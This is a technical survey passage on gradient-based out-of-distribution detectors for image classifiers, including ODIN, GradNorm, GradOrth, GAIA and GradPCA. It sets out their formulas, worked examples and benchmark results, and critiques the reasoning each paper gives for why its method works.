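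Under this design, two images can have the same logits but different scores. If one image has h values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 with g = 0.1, its logits are 8, 1 and 0. Another image with h values of 0.4, 0.05 and 0 and g = 0.05 has the same logits, and so the same class probabilities. The first image's score is 0.8, and the second's is 0.4.

The divisor g acts like a temperature that the network computes for each image. Training can reduce the loss either by raising h for the correct class or by shrinking g. Hsu and colleagues argue that h is harder to raise for images far from the bulk of the training data, so training shrinks g for them and leaves h low. They acknowledge that the structure encourages this outcome but doesn't guarantee it. The method is not post-hoc, because it requires training a classifier with the new last layer. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.9%.

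For the perturbation, they try six values of ε between 0.0025 and 0.08 and choose the one that gives held-out ID images the highest total score:

ε* = argmax_ε Σ S(x̂), summed over held-out ID images

The search for ε relies on the observation by Liang and colleagues that the step tends to raise ID scores more than OOD scores. If so, an ε that raises ID scores a lot should also separate the two groups. But the search doesn't test whether OOD scores rise less, which they must for the step to help.

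The table shows FPR95 in per cent for DenseNets. Hsu and colleagues report the percentage of OOD images rejected, and FPR95 is 100% minus that figure.

| Training data and OOD set | MSP | ODIN tuned on OOD images | ODIN with T = 1000 and ε from ID images | DeConf-C with ε from ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet resized | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
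| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet resized | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

DeConf-C did best in all four cases without seeing any OOD images. Ordinary ODIN had mixed results without OOD tuning. On CIFAR-10, it lost most of its advantage over MSP, and its AUROC was lower than MSP's on all five sets of photographs from the 2017 tests, for example 88.2% against 92.1% on cropped Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 against resized Tiny ImageNet, it did better than the version tuned on OOD images. The OOD-tuned figures come from the paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues, so differences between the trained networks may account for part of these gaps.

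Hsu and colleagues also separated changes of class from changes of style in an experiment on DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes in several styles, including photographs, sketches and very simple drawings. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on the rest. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with no detector tuned on OOD images.

| OOD set | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
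|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Simple drawings of known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |

ODIN and DeConf-C beat MSP whenever the style changed, but did worse when only the classes changed. This supports the suspicion that ODIN mostly detects differences in appearance. The evidence is stronger than the 2017 comparison between CIFAR-20 and Tiny ImageNet, because all the images come from one dataset and the sketches of known classes change only the style. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a sketch of a known class would not count as OOD.

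### Counting the features that affect a prediction

An attribution method explains a classifier's prediction by marking the parts of the image that contributed to it. *GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) bases a detector on the observation that such explanations looked sensible for ImageNet photographs but meaningless for iNaturalist photographs of classes the network had never seen.

GAIA works on feature maps, the grids of values that a convolutional layer computes, one per channel. It takes the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every value in these grids. An input gradient is the same kind of derivative, but taken with respect to the pixels.

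GAIA has two versions. GAIA-Z computes the share of nonzero gradient entries in each channel. Zeros are common in networks with ReLU units, because a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back. Chen, Li and colleagues found far fewer zeros for OOD images than ID images. The detector squares the shares, adds them up over all channels and layers, and takes the square root. A high result indicates an OOD image.

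They justify this with a principle from attribution theory: a feature that contributes nothing to a prediction should receive zero importance. They prove that a feature whose derivative is zero throughout the analysis receives zero importance. On their account, a network that recognises an image relies on a limited set of features, while an unfamiliar image leaves many features with small, meaningless contributions. The proof covers only the link between zero gradients and zero importance. The claim that OOD images produce fewer zeros is based on observations of the networks they tested.

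GAIA-A averages the gradient in each channel, and these averages tend to include more extreme values for OOD images. It divides them by the square root of a second average, taken from the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes with respect to the last feature map. The second average behaves in the opposite way, so the division widens the gap between in-distribution and OOD images. On ImageNet, the FPR95 was 56.72% with the first average alone, 67.02% with the second alone, and 37.42% with the ratio.

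GAIA-Z's headline result is an average FPR95 of 3.26% over five OOD sets, with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The best competing detector, a version of ASH, which removes many of the network's feature values before scoring, reached 26.36%. The advantage varies a lot with the network and the data. With a Wide ResNet, GAIA-Z averaged 17.96% and accepted 53.31% of Tiny ImageNet images, slightly more than MSP did. On ImageNet, both GAIA-A and GAIA-Z did worse than the best version of ASH, which reached 32.18%. Chen, Li and colleagues also report poor performance on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Researchers rarely use existing attribution methods on these networks.

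### How much an image would change the network

For the target label that a weight gradient requires, Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use a "confounding label", one unlike any label in the training data. For a ten-class network, a label that marks all ten classes as correct would qualify. They compute the binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

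L = −Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

Here y_i is 1 if the label marks class i as correct and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the network's probability for class i. A backward pass gives the gradient of this loss for each set of parameters. Lee and AlRegib compute the squared L2 norm of each gradient, which is the sum of its squared entries, and represent the image by the list of these values.

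They expect these numbers to be larger for unfamiliar images. The network already has suitable features for a familiar image, so training would only have to connect those features to the confounding label. An unfamiliar image would also require changing the features.

The detector doesn't depend on this expectation. Lee and AlRegib train a second, binary classifier on the lists from ID and OOD images, and it can learn that large gradients in a given layer indicate either an OOD image or an ID image. Good detection therefore wouldn't confirm their explanation.

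Huang and colleagues object that the second classifier learns from the OOD datasets used in the test, so it may not work on other data. They trained it on ID images and uniform noise instead and tested it on ImageNet. Its FPR95 averaged 70.15%, close to the 71.03% of the energy score. It did much better on textures, at 43.39%, but on the Places scenes it accepted 87.90% of images, more than MSP did. Uniform noise may be a poor substitute for most OOD photographs, so the rerun does not show how well the method works with suitable training data.

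### GradNorm: larger gradients for familiar images

Huang and colleagues dropped the second classifier and used the size of the gradient itself as the score. GradNorm compares the network's prediction with the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The score is

S(x) = ‖ ∂D_KL(u ‖ softmax(f(x))) / ∂W ‖₁

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. W contains the weights of the last layer, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradient equals that of the cross-entropy loss averaged over all C labels, so a program can compute it with a standard loss function.

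A high score indicates an ID image, whereas Lee and AlRegib expect the reverse. Huang and colleagues reason that the network usually puts most of its probability on one class for an ID image, so its prediction is further from uniform and training towards the uniform target would change the weights more. They also show that the score is the product of a term from the features and a term from the output probabilities.

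The choice of target determines whether images classified with higher confidence have larger or smaller gradients. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target value. Suppose a three-class network gives its top class a probability of 84.4%. With a one-hot target, which assigns the predicted class a probability of 1, the derivative for that class has an absolute value of 0.156. With a uniform target, which assigns each class 1/3, it is 0.511. If the top probability rises to 98%, the first value falls to 0.02 and the second rises to 0.647.

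The main test used a ResNet trained on ImageNet, with subsets of iNaturalist, two scene datasets (SUN and Places) and a texture dataset as OOD sets. GradNorm's FPR95 averaged 54.70%, compared with 71.03% for the energy score, 72.99% for ODIN and 76.96% for MSP. Its AUROC was 86.31%, compared with 82.74% for the energy score. ODIN used only temperature scaling in this test, because Huang and colleagues found that the perturbation did not help on ImageNet and set ε to 0. On a DenseNet, the average FPR95 was 41.00% for GradNorm and 51.29% for the energy score.

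They then varied the design, and most of the changes made detection much worse. In the table, each row changes only the setting named.

| Version of GradNorm | Average FPR95 on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Last-layer weights, L1 norm, T = 1 | 54.70% |
| Weights of the last block of layers | 65.07% |
| All parameters | 69.35% |
| Weights of the first block of layers | 73.52% |
| L2 norm | 76.83% |
| Largest entry only | 83.56% |
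| T = 2 | 55.19% |
| T = 1024 | 70.87% |

Adding the gradients of earlier layers made GradNorm's detection worse. This is convenient, since the last layer's gradient takes very little computation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole network's response to an image shows whether the image is familiar. A very high temperature like ODIN's didn't help either, because it leaves little difference between predictions for GradNorm to measure.

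One-hot targets did far worse than uniform ones. ID images had smaller gradients with one-hot targets, so Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of the score, but the scores of ID and OOD images still overlapped heavily. On SUN, FPR95 was 46.48% with the uniform target, 48.35 points lower than with the one-hot target. The one-hot FPR95 must therefore have been about 95%, which is what random scores would achieve.

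GradNorm's final recipe has no hyperparameters, as Huang and colleagues say, but its results depend heavily on the choice of layer, norm and target. They compared these choices on the same four OOD sets that they used for the main result. The best norm also varies between sets. On textures, using an exponent of 0.8 instead of 1 in the norm would have cut FPR95 from 61.42% to 33.40%, but worsened the results on the other three sets.

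GradNorm's success also does not carry over reliably to other networks. Huang and colleagues tested it on a small ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and reported an average FPR95 of 28.39%, compared with 60.53% for MSP. Chen, Li and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-34 trained on the same dataset and found 64.31%, worse than MSP's 50.58%. The two tests used partly different OOD sets, but both included SVHN, where GradNorm's FPR95 was 17.76% in the first and 62.47% in the second.

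### Keeping only the familiar part of the gradient

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, argue that the full gradient may contain noise and that a detector should keep only the part that matters for ID data. They use the same uniform target and last-layer weights as GradNorm, but add two steps:

1. Before any testing, they run a small number of ID images through the network and collect the feature vectors in a matrix. For ImageNet they use ten images per class. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these vectors are largest, and they keep enough directions to account for 97% of the matrix's total squared size. The directions they keep span the "ID subspace".
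2. For each new image, they compute the last layer's gradient and project it onto the ID subspace. The score is the L2 norm of the projection, and a low score indicates an OOD image.

Their argument starts from the gradient of a linear layer's weights, which is Ωxᵀ, where x here is the feature vector that the layer receives and Ω is a vector of errors in the layer's output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x, so training on ID images can only change the weights in directions that those images' feature vectors span. A gradient that lies mostly outside the ID subspace must therefore come from an image whose features are unlike those of the training data.

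Suppose the ID subspace contains only the first of two features. Images with features (3, 1) and (1, 3) then have projections of length 3 and 1, respectively. If their error vectors have the same length, their full gradients have the same L2 norm, but their GradOrth scores differ by a factor of three.

The formula also means that projecting the gradient is the same as projecting the feature vector, since Ω stays unchanged. GradOrth's score therefore equals the length of Ω times the length of the projected features, and computing it doesn't require a backward pass. The score is a length, although Behpour and colleagues illustrate the method with the angle between the gradient and the subspace. An OOD image with very large features could therefore score highly even if most of its gradient lies outside the subspace.

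With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they report an average FPR95 of 18.57%, although their results for the four OOD sets average 18.88%. They report 22.73% for the best version of ASH and 40.29% for GradNorm. They also tested ExGrad, which Igoe and colleagues built by averaging gradient norms over the predicted probabilities, and found 47.40%.

GradOrth also did fairly well on near-OOD images, where gains are usually small. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 41.7%, compared with 46.9% for ODIN and 59.7% for MSP. In the reverse direction, its improvement over MSP was smaller, with an FPR95 of 78.6% compared with 81.1%. Behpour and colleagues also repeated the DomainNet experiment. On photographs of new classes, where ODIN had done worse than MSP, GradOrth reached an AUROC of 79.3%, compared with 75.1% for MSP.

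The choice of norm shows how easily researchers can explain a result after the fact. GradNorm works best with the L1 norm, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because that norm captures information equally from all dimensions. GradOrth works best with the L2 norm, and Behpour and colleagues give the same reason. That reason suits the L1 norm better, because the L2 norm gives more influence to large entries. Behpour and colleagues also argue more specifically that the L2 norm measures the length of a projection.

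### Removing the features that raise confidence

Gradient Short-Circuit, which Gu, Qiao and Li introduced in the 2025 paper of that name, changes the features instead of the pixels. It works as follows:

1. The network computes a feature vector F and the logits, and the largest logit determines the predicted class c.
2. The detector takes the gradient g of that class's logit with respect to F.
3. It sets to zero the 5% of features with the largest gradient entries in absolute value.
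4. It estimates the new logits from the old ones by assuming that they change linearly with the features, which avoids a second forward pass.
5. It computes the energy score from the estimated logits. A high score indicates an ID image.

Gu, Qiao and Li argue that an OOD image often gets a high logit because a few features happen to match the predicted class. An ID image has support from many features, so losing a few of them matters less. Suppose the predicted class has weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1. An ID image with features (1, 2, 2, 2) and an OOD image with features (3, 0, 0, 0) both get a logit of 9. Without the first feature, the ID image's logit falls to 6 and the OOD image's falls to 0.

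They motivate the method by claiming that gradient directions are consistent around ID images and conflict around OOD images. This claim does not fit their default setting, used for most networks, which takes F from the layer just before the logits. In a standard ResNet or DenseNet the last layer is linear, so the logit of class c is w_c · F + b_c, and its gradient with respect to F is w_c, the weight vector of the class. Every image that the network assigns to class c therefore has the same gradient, whether it is ID or OOD.

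In these networks, the detector therefore removes a fixed set of features for each predicted class. The linear estimate of the logits is exact, and the gradient can be read from the weights, so no backward pass is needed. The idea that OOD images depend on a few features may still be right, but a good result would support that idea and not the claim about conflicting gradients. The backward pass also makes the method look slower than it has to be, since the method took 1.98 times as long as MSP in the timing test.

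With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports an average FPR95 of 7.91% over six OOD sets. The best competing detector, ConjNorm, which estimates how densely ID data fill the feature space, reached 13.92%, and ODIN reached 24.57%. Some of the paper's other results call for more caution. For CIFAR-100, the main comparison gives 23.15%, but the test of design choices gives 25.75% for what appears to be the same configuration. On ImageNet, MSP, ODIN and the energy score each have the same results with a ResNet-50 as with a MobileNetV2. Behpour and colleagues list the same figures for the MobileNet but different ones for the ResNet-50, which suggests a copying error in the ResNet-50 comparison.

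### The detectors side by side

The table lists passes beyond the forward pass that labels the image. Some detectors compute a backward pass even though the formula for a linear last layer gives the gradient without one.

| Detector | Gradient taken with respect to | Loss or score differentiated | Expected direction | Extra passes per image | OOD data for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Pixels | Distance to the closest class | Step raises ID scores more | One backward and one forward for each layer used | Yes, in the original |
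| Generalized ODIN | Pixels | Largest h_i | Step raises ID scores more | One backward and one forward | No, but needs a newly trained classifier |
| GAIA | Feature maps | Predicted class's logit (GAIA-Z) or log-probabilities of all classes (GAIA-A) | More non-zero or extreme gradients for OOD | One backward, which GAIA-A splits into two stages | No |
| Lee and AlRegib | Weights in all layers | Binary cross-entropy with a confounding label | Larger for OOD | One backward | Yes, to train the second classifier |
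| GradNorm | Last-layer weights | Divergence from a uniform prediction | Larger for ID | Last layer only | No |
| GradOrth | Last-layer weights | Cross-entropy with a uniform target | Larger projection for ID | Last layer only | No, but needs some ID images |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | Features before the last layer | Predicted class's logit | Removing features lowers OOD scores more | Partial backward, unnecessary if the last layer is linear | No |

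## What the mathematics explains

Researchers agree on the formulas for gradient-based detectors but disagree about why the detectors work. For ODIN and GradNorm, a few steps of algebra show which properties of an image's logits, features and gradients determine its rank. The algebra holds for any image, so it can't show that in-distribution images rank higher without a further assumption about the data.

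### Temperature and the mean logit margin

Let Δ_i be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i, and let C be the number of classes. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_ŷ/T) gives

S(x; T) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠ŷ} exp(−Δ_i/T))

If T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δ_i/T) is close to 1 − Δ_i/T + Δ_i²/(2T²). Liang and colleagues substitute this approximation and collect the terms into two averages over the other C − 1 classes. U1 is the average of the gaps, which is the mean logit margin, and U2 is the average of their squares:

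S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (C − ((C − 1)/T) · (U1 − U2/(2T)))

The score therefore rises with U1 − U2/(2T). As T grows, the U2 term shrinks and the ranking approaches the ranking by U1 alone. In the earlier three-class example, input A has gaps of 3.8 and 9.0, so U1 is 6.4 and U2 is 47.7. U2/(2T) is then about 0.24 at T = 100, or 4% of U1, and about 0.024 at T = 1000. This fits the finding by Liang and colleagues that detection hardly changes once T exceeds 100.

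Their Proposition 1 makes the limit exact for a detector without a perturbation. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

T · (C − 1/S) = Σ_{i≠ŷ} T · (1 − exp(−Δ_i/T)) → Σ_{i≠ŷ} Δ_i = (C − 1) · U1 as T → ∞

The left side increases whenever S increases, so a threshold on it accepts the same images as a threshold on S. At very high temperatures, the detector therefore makes almost the same decisions as one that uses U1. Because U1 does not depend on T, the detector's error rate approaches a constant as T rises.

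The proposition does not imply that this constant is lower than the error rate at T = 1. The earlier pair of images, with gaps of 6 and 6 (ID) and 3 and 10 (OOD), shows how it can be higher. The ID image has the higher score until about T = 12, and the OOD image has the higher score at every temperature above that.

The case for a high temperature therefore rests on observations. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that ID images tended to have a larger U1 than OOD images. Among images with similar values of U1, the ID images also had a larger U2. Since U2 equals U1² plus the variance of the gaps, their gaps were less even. Liang and colleagues suggest this happens because some classes share features, as dogs and cats do, while others have little in common.

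For a given U1, uneven gaps lower the softmax score. The expansion shows this for large T, and it holds at every temperature because the exponential function is convex, which makes the sum of exp(−Δ_i/T) smallest when all gaps are equal. At a low temperature, the unevenness that Liang and colleagues observed in ID images therefore lowers their scores, and raising the temperature removes most of this effect.

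### High temperature and the top logit

U1 equals C/(C − 1) times the difference between the top logit and the average logit. If the average logit varies little between images, ranking images by U1 is nearly the same as ranking them by the top logit.

Training gives some reason to expect little variation. For each training image, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent does not change the sum of the last layer's class weight vectors. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero.

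In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared ODIN with the top logit on a pretrained ResNet adapted to CIFAR-100. Their FPR95 scores differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on each of six OOD sets. The algebra predicts this for ODIN with a high temperature and a negligible perturbation.

### What the perturbation adds

Let g be the gradient of log S with respect to the pixels. A small change d_k in each pixel value changes log S by approximately Σ_k g_k d_k. ODIN chooses d_k = ε · sign(g_k), so every term in the sum becomes ε · |g_k|:

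log S(x̃; T) = log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇_x log S(x; T)‖₁ + o(ε)

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than ε. If an image had only three pixel values, with gradient entries of 2, −1 and 0.5, ODIN with a step of 0.01 would raise the first and third values and lower the second. The score would rise by about 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.035. If the error term is ignored, no other change of at most ε per pixel value raises the score more.

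The derivation gives the size of the gain for any image, regardless of its source. It holds when ε is small enough that the gradient stays nearly constant along the step and the predicted class doesn't change.

Liang and colleagues analyse temperature and perturbation separately. The following combination is not in their paper but follows from their two expansions. At large T,

log S(x; T) ≈ −log C + ((C − 1)/(C · T)) · U1(x)

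The gradient of log S is then a positive multiple of the gradient of U1, so the two have the same signs and ODIN steps in the direction that raises U1. The final score ranks the altered images by U1 as well. At large T, ODIN therefore ranks images approximately by

U1(x) + ε · ‖∇_x U1(x)‖₁

In the earlier example, the gradient of U1 has a norm of 900 at input A and 405 at input B, so the formula reproduces their average gaps after the step, about 7.7 for A and 5.1 for B.

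The formula no longer contains T, so a program could rank images by U1 directly and avoid working with probabilities that differ only in the fourth decimal place. The formula also shows how ODIN weighs the size of the margin against the size of its gradient. At ε = 0.0014, an increase of 714 in the gradient norm makes up for a margin that is smaller by one. For a ReLU network, the approximation of U1(x̃) is exact as long as the step stays in one linear region and the top class does not change.

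### Why gradients shrink at T = 1

The gradient behaves differently at an ordinary temperature. The formula for the gradient of the log softmax score can also take the form

∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T) = (1/T) · Σ_{i≠ŷ} S_i(x; T) · ∇_x Δ_i(x)

Each gap's gradient is weighted by the probability of the corresponding class, and these weights add up to 1 − S_ŷ. At T = 1, the total weight is only 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident, so the gradient is tiny unless the gaps change extremely fast. At T = 1000, every class has a probability close to 1/C, so the total weight is nearly the same for all images.

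The following invented example has two classes and therefore only one gap.

| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two logits | 8 | 3 |
| Norm of the gap's gradient | 900 | 400 |
| Norm of the log score's gradient at T = 1 | 0.30 | 19.0 |
| Norm of the log score's gradient at T = 1000 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With the same network and images, the OOD image's gradient is 63 times as large as the ID image's at T = 1, but the ID image's gradient is more than twice as large as the OOD image's at T = 1000.

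Despite this reversal, ODIN ranks the two images identically at both temperatures. With ε = 0.0014, the step raises the gaps to 9.26 and 3.56 whichever temperature ODIN uses, and a larger gap always means a higher score. At T = 1, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.047 to 0.028, but a threshold detector depends only on their order.

A very small step can only change the order of images whose scores were already almost equal, so the informative comparison is between ID and OOD images with the same score. Liang and colleagues found that, at the same score, ID images tended to have larger gradient norms at both T = 1 and T = 1000. Holding the score fixed also fixes the total weight 1 − S_ŷ, which largely removes the shrinkage from the comparison.

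The shrinking gradient may explain part of the conflict between ODIN and the detector by Chen, Yeh and colleagues, which relies on OOD scores falling further than ID scores. For small steps at T = 1, OOD scores should fall further if the model is more confident on ID images, because the gradient for those images is then so small that their scores barely change.

### The gradient of the last layer's weights

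GradNorm's score has an exact formula that needs no approximation. The last layer computes each logit as f_j = Σ_i W_ij h_i + b_j, where h is the feature vector and b_j is a constant. The weight W_ij affects only the logit f_j, and f_j changes at the rate h_i when the weight changes. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂W_ij = h_i · e_j, where e_j = ∂L/∂f_j

Each entry of the gradient is thus a feature multiplied by an output error. Adding up the absolute values over all i and j gives a product of two sums, ‖h‖₁ · ‖e‖₁. For the cross-entropy loss with target probabilities t_j, the error is e_j = (p_j − t_j)/T. GradNorm's target is 1/C for every class, so

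GradNorm(x) = (1/T) · ‖h‖₁ · Σ_j |p_j − 1/C|

Huang and colleagues derived this product. Igoe and colleagues pointed out that its second factor is twice the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. GradNorm therefore multiplies the feature norm by twice the distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution.

The table shows the result for a feature norm of 3 at T = 1, along with the result for a one-hot target.

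| Predicted probabilities | Uniform target | One-hot target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 × (0.467 + 0.233 + 0.233) = 2.8 | 3 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.2 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 × (0.647 + 0.323 + 0.323) = 3.88 | 3 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.12 |

Claims that familiar images have larger or smaller weight gradients therefore mean little unless they specify the target.

The product may also explain why one-hot targets did badly in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Suppose an ID image has a feature norm of 6 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, while an OOD image has a feature norm of 3 and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With a one-hot target, both scores are 1.2, because the ID image's larger feature norm offsets its smaller error. With a uniform target, the scores are 6.8 for the ID image and 2.8 for the OOD image, because both factors are larger for the ID image.

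ExGrad, which averages gradient norms over the predicted probabilities, has a similar conflict between its factors. For label k, the sum of the absolute errors is 2(1 − p_k)/T, so the average for the last layer is

ExGrad(x) = (2/T) · ‖h‖₁ · Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)

The last sum is 0.34 for the first set of probabilities in the table and 0.039 for the second. Greater confidence therefore lowers the score, while larger features raise it. If ID images have both, the two effects oppose each other.

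The product form also casts doubt on an explanation of how temperature affects GradNorm. Huang and colleagues attribute its poor results at high temperatures to the second factor approaching zero. But a factor that shrinks in the same proportion for every image leaves the ranking unchanged. At large T, p_j − 1/C is approximately (f_j − f̄)/(C · T), where f̄ is the average logit, so GradNorm ranks images by

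‖h‖₁ · Σ_j |f_j − f̄|

The relevant change replaces the probabilities' distance from uniform with the spread of all the logits. The poor results imply that this spread separated the images less well than that distance did in the tests.

### How far the factorisation reaches

GradNorm on the last layer contains no information beyond the features and the predicted probabilities. This follows from an identity, so it holds regardless of the data or how well the network was trained. Igoe and colleagues use the identity to argue that the gradient itself is unnecessary, and they tested replacements for each of its factors.

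The identity holds for other norms too. The Lp norm of the gradient equals the Lp norm of the features times the Lp norm of the errors, so choosing a norm for the gradient also means choosing one for the features.

In an earlier fully connected layer, the weight gradient of one image is still a product of the layer's input and the error that reaches its output. But that error depends on all the later weights and on which ReLU units are active, so the final probabilities no longer determine it. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions in the image, so its gradient is a sum of the products from all of them. These products can partly cancel, so the norm need not be a simple product. The algebra therefore does not rule out that gradients from earlier layers carry further information.

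### What the derivations assume about the data

The formulas explain detection only if ID images tend to have larger margins, steeper margins or larger features than OOD images, and none of the derivations shows that they do. U1 is a number that the network computes for an image, and the same steps apply whether the image shows a cat, a chest X-ray or random noise.

The scaling result by Hein and colleagues rules out a guarantee for every possible OOD input, because U1 and the feature norm also grow without limit as the input is scaled up. Some OOD inputs therefore have larger margins and feature norms than any given ID image. A guarantee restricted to realistic images remains possible, but it would need a precise definition of a realistic image.

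Some writers present gradient size as a general property of unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes OOD inputs as typically having larger input gradients, and cites Huang and colleagues in support. But Huang and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the network's weights, and with GradNorm's uniform target they found larger gradients for ID inputs.

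### Curvature and confidence

Some recent work studies second derivatives instead of gradients. The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives, and its size measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was about 203 on ID data, 1,228 on near-OOD data and 3,417 on far-OOD data. It increased in the same order for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on two versions of ImageNet.

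Their detector, FOLD, uses a cheaper Hessian, that of the energy function log Σ_j exp(f_j) with respect to the last layer's features. Its score is the trace of this matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. For a linear last layer, writing out the trace gives

tr(H) = Σ_j p_j · ‖w_j − w̄‖²

Here w_j is the weight vector of class j and w̄ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The trace measures how much the weight vectors vary among the classes with high predicted probability. If one class has all the probability, there is no variation and the trace is zero.

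If the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the trace equals Σ_j p_j (1 − p_j), the second factor in ExGrad. This sum is 0.34 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.039 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Low curvature in the features can therefore result from high confidence. A theory based on this curvature would still have to explain why the network is less confident about OOD images.

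Park and colleagues recognise that a large feature norm produces large logits, which push the softmax towards certainty and the Hessian towards zero, much as the input gradient shrinks at T = 1. They therefore divide the features by ‖h‖^α, where α is between 0 and 1, before computing the score. This acts like a separate temperature for each image.

The best α depended strongly on the training data. On CIFAR-10, full normalisation (α = 1) lowered FOLD's average FPR95 from 51.40% to 29.43%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, it raised the figure from 44.10% to 88.56%, while a smaller α lowered it to 40.16%. Full normalisation removes the feature norm but also shrinks every image's logits, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm on ImageNet-200 came from losing the norm and how much from flatter probabilities. A general claim that the feature norm identifies familiar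 images would have to account for the results on both datasets.

### A guarantee based on gradient directions

Seleznova and colleagues go further towards a theory of how ID data differ from OOD data. They start from the neural tangent kernel, a table of similarities between inputs. Each entry is the dot product of two inputs' weight gradients, which measures how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output for the other.

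In well-trained classifiers, this table tends to develop large entries for pairs from the same class and small entries for other pairs. Researchers call this pattern NTK alignment. Under this pattern, the gradients of images in one class lie close to the class's average gradient, so the gradients of all ID images lie close to a subspace with at most C dimensions, even though the full gradient may have millions of entries.

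GradPCA computes the average gradient of each class and finds the main directions in which these averages vary. It then subtracts the overall average from a new image's gradient and measures what fraction of the remaining vector's length lies in those directions. A low fraction indicates an OOD image.

The supporting theorem applies to any suitable vector φ(x) that a program can compute from an input, including a gradient. Let M be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the ID distribution. The argument runs as follows:

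1. Suppose that M is zero in some direction v, so that vᵀMv = 0.
2. This quantity equals the average of (v · φ(x))² over ID inputs. A square is never negative, so v · φ(x) must be zero for ID inputs, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.
3. If φ is continuous at a new input and v · φ is not zero there, the input lies outside the region that the ID distribution covers.

Suppose that all ID gradients have a third entry of zero. An input with the gradient (3, 4, 12) is then certainly OOD, because its third entry is not zero. This gradient has length 13, but its projection onto the ID subspace has length 5. An input with the gradient (3, 4, 0) may still be OOD even though its gradient lies entirely in the ID subspace, so a zero third entry does not prove that an input is ID.

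A second theorem allows for errors in estimating M. Let M have rank C, let λ be its smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and let η bound the estimation error. An input is certainly OOD if the squared fraction of its vector's length in the estimated subspace is below

1 − 2η/(λ − η)

With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.78. If η reaches a third of λ, the limit falls to zero and the theorem no longer certifies any input. The method therefore needs a clear separation between the directions that ID gradients use and all others. NTK alignment is an observed regularity that only approximates this condition, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a detector's decisions on a real network.

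Seleznova and colleagues also prove a necessary condition, which is that other inputs can reach some direction that the ID vectors do not use. Logits usually do not meet this condition, because the logits of ID images span all C dimensions. The argument therefore offers no similar guarantee for detectors that use only logits. They place ODIN in a separate category of methods that look for abnormal behaviour in the network.

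Even for gradients, the theorems do not show that most OOD inputs leave the ID subspace. Seleznova and colleagues argue that most probably do, because the space of gradients has so many dimensions. They also note that no detector is best for every OOD distribution. GradPCA divides by the length of the centred gradient, so its theory is about direction and gives no reason to expect gradients to be larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, or the reverse.

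## Measurements of whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients

ODIN's small upward step helps if in-distribution (ID) images have larger input gradients than OOD images with similar scores, and a downward step helps if they have smaller ones. Researchers have measured gradients and related quantities on trained networks, and their results seem to conflict. But several of them measured different things, so the comparison depends on the loss, temperature, network and data used for each result.

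### Larger input gradients for CIFAR-10 images

Liang and colleagues observed larger gradient norms for ID images than for OOD images on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At T = 1000, the difference appeared for most OOD sets, both across all images and among images with the same softmax score.

At T = 1, where high confidence shrinks the gradient, they report only the comparison at equal scores, which does not show which group has larger gradients overall. They plot all these results without giving averages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

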